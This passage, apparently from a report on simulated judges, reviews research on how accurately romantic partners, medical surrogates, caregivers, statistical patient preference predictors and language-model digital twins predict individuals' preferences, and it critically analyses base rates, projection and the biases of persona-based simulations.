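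Some of the errors arose because the preferences were unstable. Six to eight weeks after the first session, 100 of the 116 participants rated all the items again, and they gave the same rating only 53.1% of the time. Their partners had correctly predicted 45.5% of the ratings that stayed the same and 34.0% of those that changed. Instability can't explain all the errors, since partners correctly predicted only 35.4% of the kitchen ratings that stayed the same.

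Partners' accuracy can be rescaled against the 53.1% self-consistency ceiling, just as a model's can. Their accuracy was 54% of the way from chance to the ceiling, but only 2% of the way from the base rate to the ceiling. A simulated judge that barely beats the base rate on unfamiliar items may therefore predict about as well as a spouse.

### Confidence without accuracy

The participants believed they had correctly predicted 61.7% of their partner's ratings, even though the researchers had told them guessing would get 25% right. Their estimate was higher than the percentage of ratings that the partners themselves could reproduce two months later.

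Swann and Gill found similar overconfidence. On average, dating partners thought they had named the exact rating for 21.8 of the 37 activities, but they had done so for only 10.8. More confident people were hardly more accurate, except on self-esteem, where the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.53. The correlation was 0.16 for activities, which is not statistically significant, and also close to zero for questions about sexual history and abilities such as intelligence and athleticism.

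People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident, but generally no more accurate. The roommates' average confidence in their predictions about activities rose from 62.5% to 72.1% in six weeks, while their accuracy did not improve significantly. Swann and Gill argue that this happens because people build up a richer picture of each other over time, and a rich picture feels reliable whether or not its details are relevant. For example, someone who knows that their partner goes to church and gives to charity may feel surer that the partner has had few lovers, even though neither fact shows this.

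People also overestimate how well their partners know them. Participants in the study with 118 items expected their partners to predict 63.9% of their ratings. Gershoff and Johar (2006) found that people overestimate how well their friends know their tastes, especially when the friends are close. A human proxy's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which predictions to trust, and the target person's confidence in the proxy is not much better.

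### Common tastes and rare ones

Partners look more knowledgeable when they only have to predict whether the other person would like something. Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, asked 199 newlywed Dutch couples which of 12 restaurant dishes they and their partner would order. They also tested 20 couples on cuisines, holidays and well-known films, and reanalysed the 118 items after reducing the four-point scale to "like" and "dislike". Their counts give these results:

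| Items | Couples | More common answer for every item | Partners' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant dishes | 199 | 66% | 74% |
| Cuisines | 20 | 80% | 84% |
| Holidays | 20 | 74% | 84% |
| Well-known films | 20 | 60% | 72% |
| Unusual dishes | 58 | 64% | 74% |
| Little-known films | 58 | 53% | 69% |
| Small kitchens | 58 | 59% | 58% |

Partners beat the rule by 4 to 16 points in every category except kitchens. But the rule is weak because it gives the same answer for every item in a category. A stranger who knew which dishes are popular would also beat it, as would anyone with ordinary tastes who used their own answers as predictions. The earlier analysis's 39.9% baseline was harder to beat because it used the most common rating of each item.

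Stereotypical preferences, those that most people in a group share, are easier to predict. The newlyweds correctly predicted 78% of the dishes their partner would order and 62% of those their partner would not. Most people would order most of the dishes, so "yes" was a good guess. People disliked most of the kitchens, so partners predicted dislikes more accurately than likes.

Pollmann and Scheibehenne argue that people nevertheless have more specific knowledge of rare preferences than of common ones. They divide the number of correct predictions by the number expected if the predictions were unrelated to which dishes the partner liked. Among the newlyweds, this ratio averaged 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for the rarer dislikes. They suggest that people save effort by remembering a general tendency plus the exceptions, as a waitress might remember that everyone at the table ordered beer except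 one person.

The idea is plausible, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. On average, people correctly predicted 6.19 likes, compared with an expected 5.02, and 2.64 dislikes, compared with an expected 1.49. The surplus is about 1.2 dishes in both cases, and it has to be the same because, once the total numbers of likes and dislikes are fixed, every extra correct like brings an extra correct dislike. Dividing the same surplus by a smaller expected number always gives the rarer preference a larger ratio.

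The plain percentages matter more to anyone who relies on a proxy. Proxies more often miss the preferences that set a person apart from the majority, and a base-rate prediction can't supply those. Practice may help. Newlyweds predicted their partners' likes more accurately than their dislikes, by 11 points if they cooked dinner at least three times a week and by 30 points if they hardly ever cooked.

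### Food preferences in a national panel

*Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) tested a much larger and more typical group, 2,854 members of a nationally representative German panel who lived with their partners. Both partners in each couple rated the same six foods from 1 to 7 and predicted each other's ratings. The foods came from a list of 18 common ones, including honey, peanuts, liquorice and tofu sausage.

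The predictions were off by 1.06 points on average. A random guess would be off by about 1.7 points if the partner's real rating was in the middle of the scale and by 3 points if it was at either end. Scheibehenne and colleagues did not calculate how far off someone would be if they predicted the average rating for each food, so the result doesn't show how much partners knew about each other beyond what people generally like.

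Extreme preferences were easier to predict, even though they leave more room for error. With the other factors held constant, the error fell by 0.23 points for each point between the partner's rating and the middle of the scale. Unusual tastes were harder to predict, and the error rose by 0.13 points for each point between the partner's rating and the food's average rating. People also predicted likes slightly better than dislikes. The easiest preference to predict was therefore a strong liking that many people share.

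Errors were also larger when partners' own ratings differed more, by 0.21 points for each extra point of difference. The increase would have been a full point if people had simply copied their own ratings, so they must have adjusted considerably from them.

### Whether a longer relationship helps

The two studies have conflicting results for long-term couples. The one with 118 items included 38 younger couples, who had been together for two years on average, and 20 older couples, who had been together for almost 41 years. People in the younger couples correctly predicted 42.2% of their partner's ratings, compared with 36.5% for people in the older couples.

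The older couples should have had the easier task, because people their age agreed more with one another. Predicting the most common rating in the age group would have been right 44.1% of the time for older people and 40.6% for younger people. The older couples, who had been together for four decades, were right 7.6 percentage points less often than this rule.

Older people seem to have projected their own preferences onto their partners too much. When the partners' ratings were the same, older and younger people were about equally accurate. When the ratings differed, older people predicted their own rating 48.0% of the time and were right 26.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% and 33.9% for younger people. So when people did not repeat their own rating on these items, the older ones were right about 50% of the time and the younger ones about 54%. Most of the accuracy gap thus comes from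 how often people assumed their partner agreed with them, and less from how well they judged the partner when they assumed otherwise.

In the German panel, by contrast, people who had been together longer made smaller errors, but 30 more years together reduced the error by just 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. Older people were also slightly more accurate, but only because they had usually been together longer.

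Scheibehenne and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict. The earlier study had few older couples, and they may not have been typical. Its comparison group was made up of new couples, who may be unusually attentive to each other. The couples who had been together longest in that study were also the oldest, so poorer memory, hearing or eyesight could have caused the difference. The panel was large enough to separate age from time together.

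The two studies also used different items, which may be the most useful explanation for anyone building a judge. After 30 years, a wife has probably seen her husband eat honey or leave the liquorice, so she can predict his rating from memory. She has never seen him eat a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so she has to infer his rating. More time together could give her more to remember without improving her inferences, and could even make them worse if she stops noticing how his tastes differ from hers. Neither study tested this explanation directly or followed couples over time, so both compare people who stayed together for decades with newer couples, some of whom will separate.

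Other research suggests that the length of a relationship matters little to how accurately partners predict each other. The panel study cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no correlation between relationship length and accuracy, and a study of newlyweds whose accuracy did not improve over four years. Length also mattered little among Swann and Gill's dating couples.

### When familiarity gets in the way

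Lerouge and Warlop (2006) found in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences* that telling people the right answers helps them less when they know whom they are predicting. Such feedback should help if partners predict badly because they lack information about a product category.

According to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*, researchers asked members of couples to predict which bedroom furniture their partner would like. Half knew they were predicting for their partner, while the other half believed they were predicting for a stranger. The targets' tastes were therefore equally hard to predict in both groups, and only the predictors' beliefs differed. People tended to predict more accurately when they thought the other person was a stranger.

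In some of the experiments, predictors learned their partner's real opinion after every prediction. This feedback was informative, since a partner who rejects three ornate beds in a row will probably reject a fourth. Tests confirmed that people learned from it, and they changed how much they projected their own opinions onto their partner. But when predicting the next item, those who knew the person was their partner still relied on their existing beliefs about the partner, which were less relevant to bedroom furniture. They either gave the new information little weight or interpreted it to fit those beliefs. Those who thought they were predicting a stranger's opinions had no such beliefs and relied on general knowledge, which often made their predictions more accurate.

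The exception was furniture on which the partners agreed. For those items, people relied mainly on their own taste and predicted well. The couples had been together for just over two years on average, so even after a fairly short time together, a general impression of someone can outweigh what they have just said.

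## How well families and caregivers speak for patients

Relatives also predict each other's preferences in hospitals, where the prediction may decide whether a patient receives life-saving treatment. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors first look for an advance directive, a document stating the patient's wishes. Many people never write one, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) explain in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* that if the surrogate knows too little about the patient's wishes, the decision is usually based on the patient's best interests instead.

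*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. Accuracy studies address only the factual question. A doctor or a computer could predict a patient's wishes better than the family does and still have no right to decide for the patient.

### The 68% figure

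Unconscious patients can't say which treatment they want, so researchers ask patients who can still answer to imagine being ill. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts that answer.

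Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient needed to stay alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time.

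Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Doctors were even less accurate than surrogates in several studies.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in calling surrogates no more reliable than chance, since they matched patients' answers 68% of the time and guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. But a match rate also depends on how many patients give the same answer, as the stroke drug example showed, and the 68% combines scenarios on which patients nearly all agreed with others that divided them. Some of the surrogates' errors were also unavoidable, because the same article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.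 That figure doesn't give the highest match rate surrogates could reach, because it counts patients and the 68% counts answers.

Surrogates may do worse in real decisions than in imagined ones. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that surrogates at a bedside have to understand complicated medical facts while frightened or grieving.

### Dementia and the value of talking

Families of people with dementia often have time to prepare. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates predicted the patient's wishes. Median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%.

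However, the median combines very different measures. The 75% from Miller (2019) is the share of caregivers who broadly understood what their relative valued. The 33% from Whitlatch (2009) seems to be the share of survey questions (eight out of 24) on which caregivers' average answers did not differ significantly from patients'. Neither is a rate of correct predictions, so it is hard to conclude that surrogates do better in dementia than the 68% in the earlier review.

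Clayton and colleagues also list five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with more accurate predictions, contrary to the earlier review. In one of them, Sulmasy (1998) studied 300 pairs of patients and surrogates. If the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high, which would raise an accuracy of 66% to about 79%. But Moorman found no such benefit in 2,750 pairs. Talking made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure, but it did not reduce their errors.

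Surveys can't settle the question, because families who talk about death may differ from others in many ways. Experiments could, but they have been small. In a trial with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. In another, Volandes (2009) showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave the others only a spoken description. All eight who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who did not. They had only three types of care to choose from, and 14 pairs are too few to rely on. Still, the result suggests some surrogates predict incorrectly because they can't picture the illness, a problem that a conversation about values may not fix.

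### What partners know and think they know

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, examined a broader set of wishes in a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over. On a four-point scale, respondents rated how important 11 things would be to them in the last six months of life and predicted their partner's ratings. They also answered three questions about treatment, for themselves and for their partner.

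On average, people gave their partner's exact rating for 5.1 of the 11 items and correctly judged whether the partner considered the item important for 8.6. They misjudged importance for 7.5% of partners on living without pain, 30.4% on not dying alone, and 41.8% on choosing where to die. People can guess that someone wants to avoid pain without knowing them well, but views on choosing where to die vary more, and the subject may never have come up.

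The three treatment questions allow a comparison with the base rate. On one, 94.6% said they would forgo all life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover. Opinion was more divided on the other two, which were about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in one's current health and accepting reduced awareness in exchange for relief from unbearable symptoms. People could also answer that they had no idea what their partner wanted. The table uses the published percentages and average scores, so some figures are approximate.

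| Way of predicting the partner's answer | Life-prolonging treatment | CPR and reduced awareness, average |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the majority answer | 95% | 61% |
| All partners, with "no idea" counted as a miss | 81% | 54% |
| Only partners who made a prediction | 91% | 65% |

On life-prolonging treatment, always guessing the majority view would have been more accurate than the partners' predictions, even excluding partners who said they had no idea. Where opinion was divided, partners who made a prediction were slightly more accurate than the majority rule. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make partners look more knowledgeable than they are.

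More than 80% of respondents believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. More confident respondents were somewhat more accurate, unlike the dating couples Swann and Gill studied. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well gave 0.66 more exact answers out of 11 than those who said they did not. Confidence also predicted accuracy about treatment, but part of that link comes from the scoring, because people who were unsure could choose "no idea" and score nothing.

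### Everyday care

Most decisions caregivers make are less dramatic than those about resuscitation. They concern matters such as who helps with washing, how much company a person has and where they live. Whitlatch asked 267 pairs of caregivers and people with cognitive impairment how important 24 such matters were to the person with the impairment. Caregivers generally knew which ones mattered, but they significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of them. Miller's later study of 228 pairs had a similar result, especially for who provides the care, social activities and not being a burden. In two smaller or older datasets that Clayton and colleagues summarise, caregivers underestimated the importance of every group of values the researchers measured.

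Because this error is consistently in one direction, surveying more families would not correct it. A care home that planned its services from family questionnaires would still offer too little of what residents value.

Caregivers were also less accurate when the person's thinking was impaired. In a Hong Kong study by Chau (2010), caregivers correctly predicted whether an older person wanted residential care 62.5% of the time when the person had cognitive impairment and 79.5% of the time otherwise. The caregivers may have known less about what people with impairment wanted, or those people may have answered less consistently, which would make their answers hard for anyone to predict.

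In nursing homes, staff can act as proxies too. Towsley (2022) recorded 36 residents on video describing their preferences and compared these with the answers of 50 family members and 38 staff. The answers matched 43% of the time in the control group and 58% to 66% in the intervention groups. These figures combine relatives and staff, so they don't show whether relatives or staff knew the residents better.

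### Two ways to ask a proxy

Suppose a researcher asks a daughter to rate her mother's quality of life. The researcher might want the daughter's own view or the rating her mother would give. If the mother uses a wheelchair, the daughter might consider such a life miserable but know that her mother is content. Her low rating would then be an error only if the researcher had asked for her mother's view. A comparison of proxy and patient ratings is therefore hard to interpret unless the question specifies whose view to give.

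The same ambiguity affects treatment decisions, since asking what you would choose for your husband is different from asking what he would choose. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people answered the two questions differently. Participants predicted that the other person felt about risk much as they did, but made a safer choice on that person's behalf.

In their own study, Batteux and colleagues asked 12 British couples, who had been together for 41 years on average, to imagine an illness that would kill them without a burdensome treatment. The chance that the treatment would work ranged from 90% down to 10%. If it failed, the patient would die, be left bedbound or lose awareness, depending on the scenario. Participants said at which odds they would accept treatment for themselves and for their partner. On average, they accepted it for their partner at a chance of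 success about nine percentage points lower than they required for themselves. (The calculation leaves out one couple with very unusual preferences, and the direction is the same with them included.)

In interviews afterwards, nearly all participants said they meant to follow their partner's wishes, but they also spoke of giving the partner a better chance of living. The researchers had deliberately not told them which standard to apply, so some of what looks like poor prediction may have been a considered choice to protect the partner. The prompt for a simulated judge can be just as unclear. If it asks "Which answer is better for this user?", the model may pick the answer it rates as good for the user instead of the one the user would choose.

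### Which way surrogates err on treatment

Other research also suggests that surrogates lean towards treatment. According to Batteux and colleagues, surrogates tend to predict that patients would want treatment, so they are more accurate about patients who do. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates chose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted.

Surrogates do not all err in the same direction. In a study of 64 pairs by Schmid (2010), which Clayton and colleagues include, White surrogates whose families had done little planning tended to choose too much treatment, while Black surrogates in the same position tended to choose too little. A single correction would not suit both groups, as with the employment surveys.

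### Projection of the surrogate's own wishes

Relatives start from their own preferences when they predict someone's medical decisions, as they do with dishes and films. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) measured how much they do this in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. They recruited 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children at a hospital in Riyadh. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by priority, first for themselves and later in the session as they thought their relative would.

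The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but at only 0.42 with the relative's real one. After the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own ranking, the second correlation fell to 0.26. If they used the standard formula, we can calculate from these three figures that the predictor's and relative's real rankings correlated at roughly 0.35. People assumed that their relatives were far more like them than they really were. If they had just given their own ranking as the prediction, it would have correlated with the relative's at about 0.35, not much below 0.42.

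Participants ranked their own priorities first, which may have encouraged them to reuse those priorities. They were also mostly healthy and 35 years old on average, so many had probably never discussed these matters.

The legal order of next of kin was a poor guide to who could best predict whether a relative would find life acceptable after certain outcomes, such as no longer recognising family or having to live in a nursing home. Participants chose "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "unsure". Siblings' predictions matched their relative's own answers 67% of the time and spouses' 55%, while those of parents and children matched 35% of the time, about what random guessing would give. Siblings may have done best because they are close in age and grew up together, which would make projecting their own views more accurate. Despite these results, participants rated their confidence as surrogates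 at 3.35 out of 4.

### Predicting patients' choices from data

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a statistical alternative, which later authors call a patient preference predictor. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these facts into a computer, which would look up what similar people say they would want in that situation. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics, the doctor would have strong evidence that this patient would too. Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the proposal as using large surveys to record people's characteristics, values and experiences along with their choices in hypothetical scenarios, and a statistical model to link those choices to the other data.

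In 2007 the necessary surveys did not exist, so Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise would not. If a scenario gave no odds, the researchers relied on whether it described the outlook positively or negatively. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier.

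The rule and the surrogates were equally accurate, but they may have been right about different patients. The rule is always wrong about a patient who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, but the patient's daughter may know of that wish. A surrogate who consulted the rule when unsure might do better than either alone, though the study did not test this.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a stronger test, which used three models trained on data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a medical record would probably contain, and the third also used personal preferences. All three were more accurate than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want CPR, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

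That is a modest achievement. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that 65.2% of the survey's respondents aged 58 or over wanted CPR, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have come within about five points of the best model. A model also always makes a prediction, while partners could say they had no idea, so the partners' score depends on how one counts those answers.

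Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a language model with additional training on text by or about the patient. This would be closer to a chatbot playing the patient than the demographic predictors were. It was meant to answer some critics of those predictors, who had objected that statistics about similar people, even when accurate, do not respect the patient's own reasons. The personalised model was still untested by April 2026. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they had not yet completed a detailed prototype.

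Researchers at Duke University have tested whether GPT-4, an older language model, can predict treatment choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave it 28 choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients, and it correctly predicted 70.5% of their other choices between two treatments. In May 2026, the same group reported results for 605 simulated kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the patient, and 80.0% after seeing five.

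In the first abstract, the researchers call GPT-4's accuracy comparable to that of surrogate decision-makers, but no surrogates predicted the same choices. The patients were also synthetic, with answers the researchers generated from data on real patients. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern in such data, but a real patient's choices may be less regular. GPT-4 also always saw at least one earlier choice by each kidney patient, so the results don't show how well it would have done from general preferences alone.

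A fair test would ask people who can still decide to respond to hypothetical scenarios, and have their surrogates and the model each predict the answers, as Earp and colleagues suggest. It would also help to include people who are close to losing capacity, and to ask them again if they recover. But an answer after recovery may differ from what the patient would have said before, because serious illness can change what people want.

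### Who should decide

Even if a predictor were right about patients' preferences 90% of the time and families 70%, it would still be unclear whether doctors should follow the predictor, because many patients care who makes the decision as well as what it is. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to decide for them.

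Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it improved accuracy. Many saw it as useful evidence, and one woman who had long made decisions for her husband compared it to a road map. A predictor might also relieve some of the strain of deciding. In one study the researchers cite, a third of the relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

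The other five said they would not use a predictor, because they based the decision on the patient's best interests and were not trying to predict the patient's choice. More generally, the surrogates thought they should determine how to make the decision, even if the patient had wanted it made differently. Patients in earlier research disagreed. Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. The interviews can't show how common these views are, and everyone was judging a tool that did not exist.

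Earp and colleagues intend their predictor as a voluntary aid to surrogates. The Bioethics Today commentary *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* questions whether its use would stay voluntary. In its example, a family believes that their mother is not benefiting from treatment and would not want to live in her current state, but the predictor's output supports a different course. Doctors might feel bound to follow the prediction because courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests.

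Patients could settle some of these conflicts by stating in their advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. But many people never write one, so hospitals would still need a default for them.

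## What a simulated judge is told about a person, and how much it helps

A simulated judge's only information about the target person is the persona, so the judge's builder has to decide what to collect about that person and how much of their time to ask for.

### Six kinds of persona

| Persona | What the prompt contains | What the person has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | Often nothing new, since these are usually on file |
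| Self-description | A paragraph in the person's own words | One short paragraph |
| Survey answers | Questions with the person's answers | Almost two and a half hours for 500 questions |
| Interview | A transcript with about 6,500 words from the person | Two hours of talking |
| Past judgments | Earlier pairs of options and the person's choices | Just under a minute per judgment |
| Past judgments with reasons | The same, plus the person's explanations | Five to six minutes per judgment |

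The survey time comes from Twin-2K-500, the interview time from Park and colleagues, and the judgment times from He and colleagues. A survey question takes about 17 seconds to answer. A recorded judgment takes several times as long, and an explained judgment takes about twenty times as long.

Park and colleagues built the first four kinds of persona for the same 1,052 people, plus one that combined the survey answers with the interview. The demographic persona was a few first-person statements about ideology, party, race, gender and age. For the self-description, participants wrote a paragraph as if introducing themselves to a stranger. One participant wrote that they were 20, came from New York City, liked sports, nature and trying new restaurants, and lived with both parents and a younger sister. An AI with a synthetic voice conducted the interviews, using a script from the American Voices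 Project, a study of American life. The script started with the person's life story, and the AI added 82 follow-up questions on average.

With every persona, the model had to answer each question "exactly as this person would", choosing from the listed options. The survey persona left out the answer to be predicted but kept other answers that could be closely related to it. For example, the General Social Survey asks about abortion in seven circumstances, so the model could see several of a person's answers about abortion when predicting another.

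### What a longer persona adds

| Persona | Matches on the General Social Survey | Share of the participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

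The two short personas did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. A paragraph about sports and restaurants contains little information about someone's views on gun laws or trust in the courts. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), as cited by He and colleagues, similarly warn that personas can be too sparse to predict preferences on a particular task. The interview and the survey answers each added about nine points to the demographic result, and together they added twelve.

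When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the material provided about three quarters of the gain over demographics. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because it would cover fewer subjects than excerpts from across a two-hour one. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the model mostly used what people said rather than how they said it.

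Some of the gain came from the model looking up facts in the interview. The researchers removed survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, but they estimated that the interview still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions about people's background, work and religion, and survey answers helped most with questions about attitudes.

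Neither helped predict decisions about real money. Participants played five economic games, in one of which they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. No persona predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice did, and the survey-based personas tracked individuals' choices less closely than the demographic one. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when real money is at stake, so interviews may also be a poor way to predict purchases.

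These figures come from a late-2026 revision in which Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. Stanford's project page lists the research as a working paper under an earlier title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and another holds shares in it.

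### The Columbia experiments

Twin-2K-500, the other founding dataset, relies on surveys alone. Its 2,058 US participants answered over 500 questions in four rounds, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities and 40 on whether they would buy products at given prices. Its creators reported that the twins' accuracy was 72%, which was 88% of the participants' own consistency, but did not compare the twins with simpler personas.

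Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, made that comparison. Some of them had also created the dataset. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the outcomes and main measures in advance.

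| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model without a persona was already 10.5 points more accurate than random answers. Fourteen demographic facts added 1.2 points, and almost two and a half hours of survey answers added another 0.2, which could be chance. (The correlation without a persona is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

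The long persona improved the correlation more, but 0.197 is still weak. The correlation was lower for political questions and for questions where people want to make a good impression. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.197 figure to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main results and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. Their highest correlation with any setup was 0.232.

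### Why the results look so different

The Columbia accuracy of 0.748 is no worse than the 72% first reported for Twin-2K-500. The new finding, from the other rows of the table, is that the model is nearly as accurate without the 500 answers. Dividing accuracy by the participants' own consistency hides how little those answers improve it.

Park and colleagues did include a demographic baseline, and their richest persona beat it by 12 points, compared with 0.2 in the Columbia study. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, whereas the Columbia measure gives partial credit, so a cautious prediction near the middle of the scale always scores fairly well. Their personality results allow a rough conversion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.65 with demographics and 0.47 with the interview and survey answers. On the Columbia measure, accuracy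 would rise from 0.838 to 0.883, a gain of 4.5 points, which is much less than 12 but still far more than 0.2.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the rest. The gap between Park and colleagues' richest persona and demographics was also about 12 points with the older GPT-4o. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks and found accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on the original result.

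A better explanation is how relevant the persona is to the question. The interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. Personality and reasoning tests are much less informative about whether someone will share a particular article. Zhang and Ma tested this directly by predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Predictions from a persona with only the most relevant of the person's other answers were nearly as good as those from a persona with everything, and predictions from demographics alone were worse.

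Choosing between two chatbot answers is probably more like answering the Columbia questions than the General Social Survey. Few interviews cover how long or how cautious someone likes an answer to be.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues later looked for the same problems in their own simulations and found that a detailed persona reduced some of them but not others.

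The twins were too much alike, which the Columbia researchers call insufficient individuation. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of a twin with the full persona differed by 17.5% of the scale from those of a twin with no persona, and by 25.2% from those of its own participant. In Park and colleagues' data, simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and their own participant 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, matching their own participant 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

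Stereotyping is a related problem. The predictions of full-persona twins differed from those of twins given only demographics by just 13.2% of the scale, so adding the 500 answers changed the predictions rather little. Zhang and Ma explain that a model can infer other facts from a single one in the prompt. If the prompt gives someone's age as 65, the model may also infer details about their retirement, health and income, because these go together in its training text. The twin of a 65-year-old who works full time may then give a retired person's answers.

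These distances somewhat exaggerate both problems. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next in ways no twin can reproduce, so two twins may be closer to each other than to the person even when one of them perfectly predicts the person's usual answer. This makes it more impressive that Park and colleagues' richest simulations agreed with the participant 3.6 points more often than with a demographic stereotype. Simulations based on self-descriptions agreed with the stereotype 15.6 points more often than with the participant.

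Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for some groups, such as people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. They call this representation bias. Park and colleagues found the same kind of gap with demographic personas, whose accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best and worst predicted education groups. Using the interview and survey answers reduced the gap to 2.7 points. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the model did not cause all of the original gap.

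The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with their participants' answers, they expressed more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive and showed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. A company that used the twins to test a hiring algorithm would therefore underestimate people's objections to it. Park and colleagues found that their simulations leaned almost neither left nor right, but they did not test attitudes to technology.

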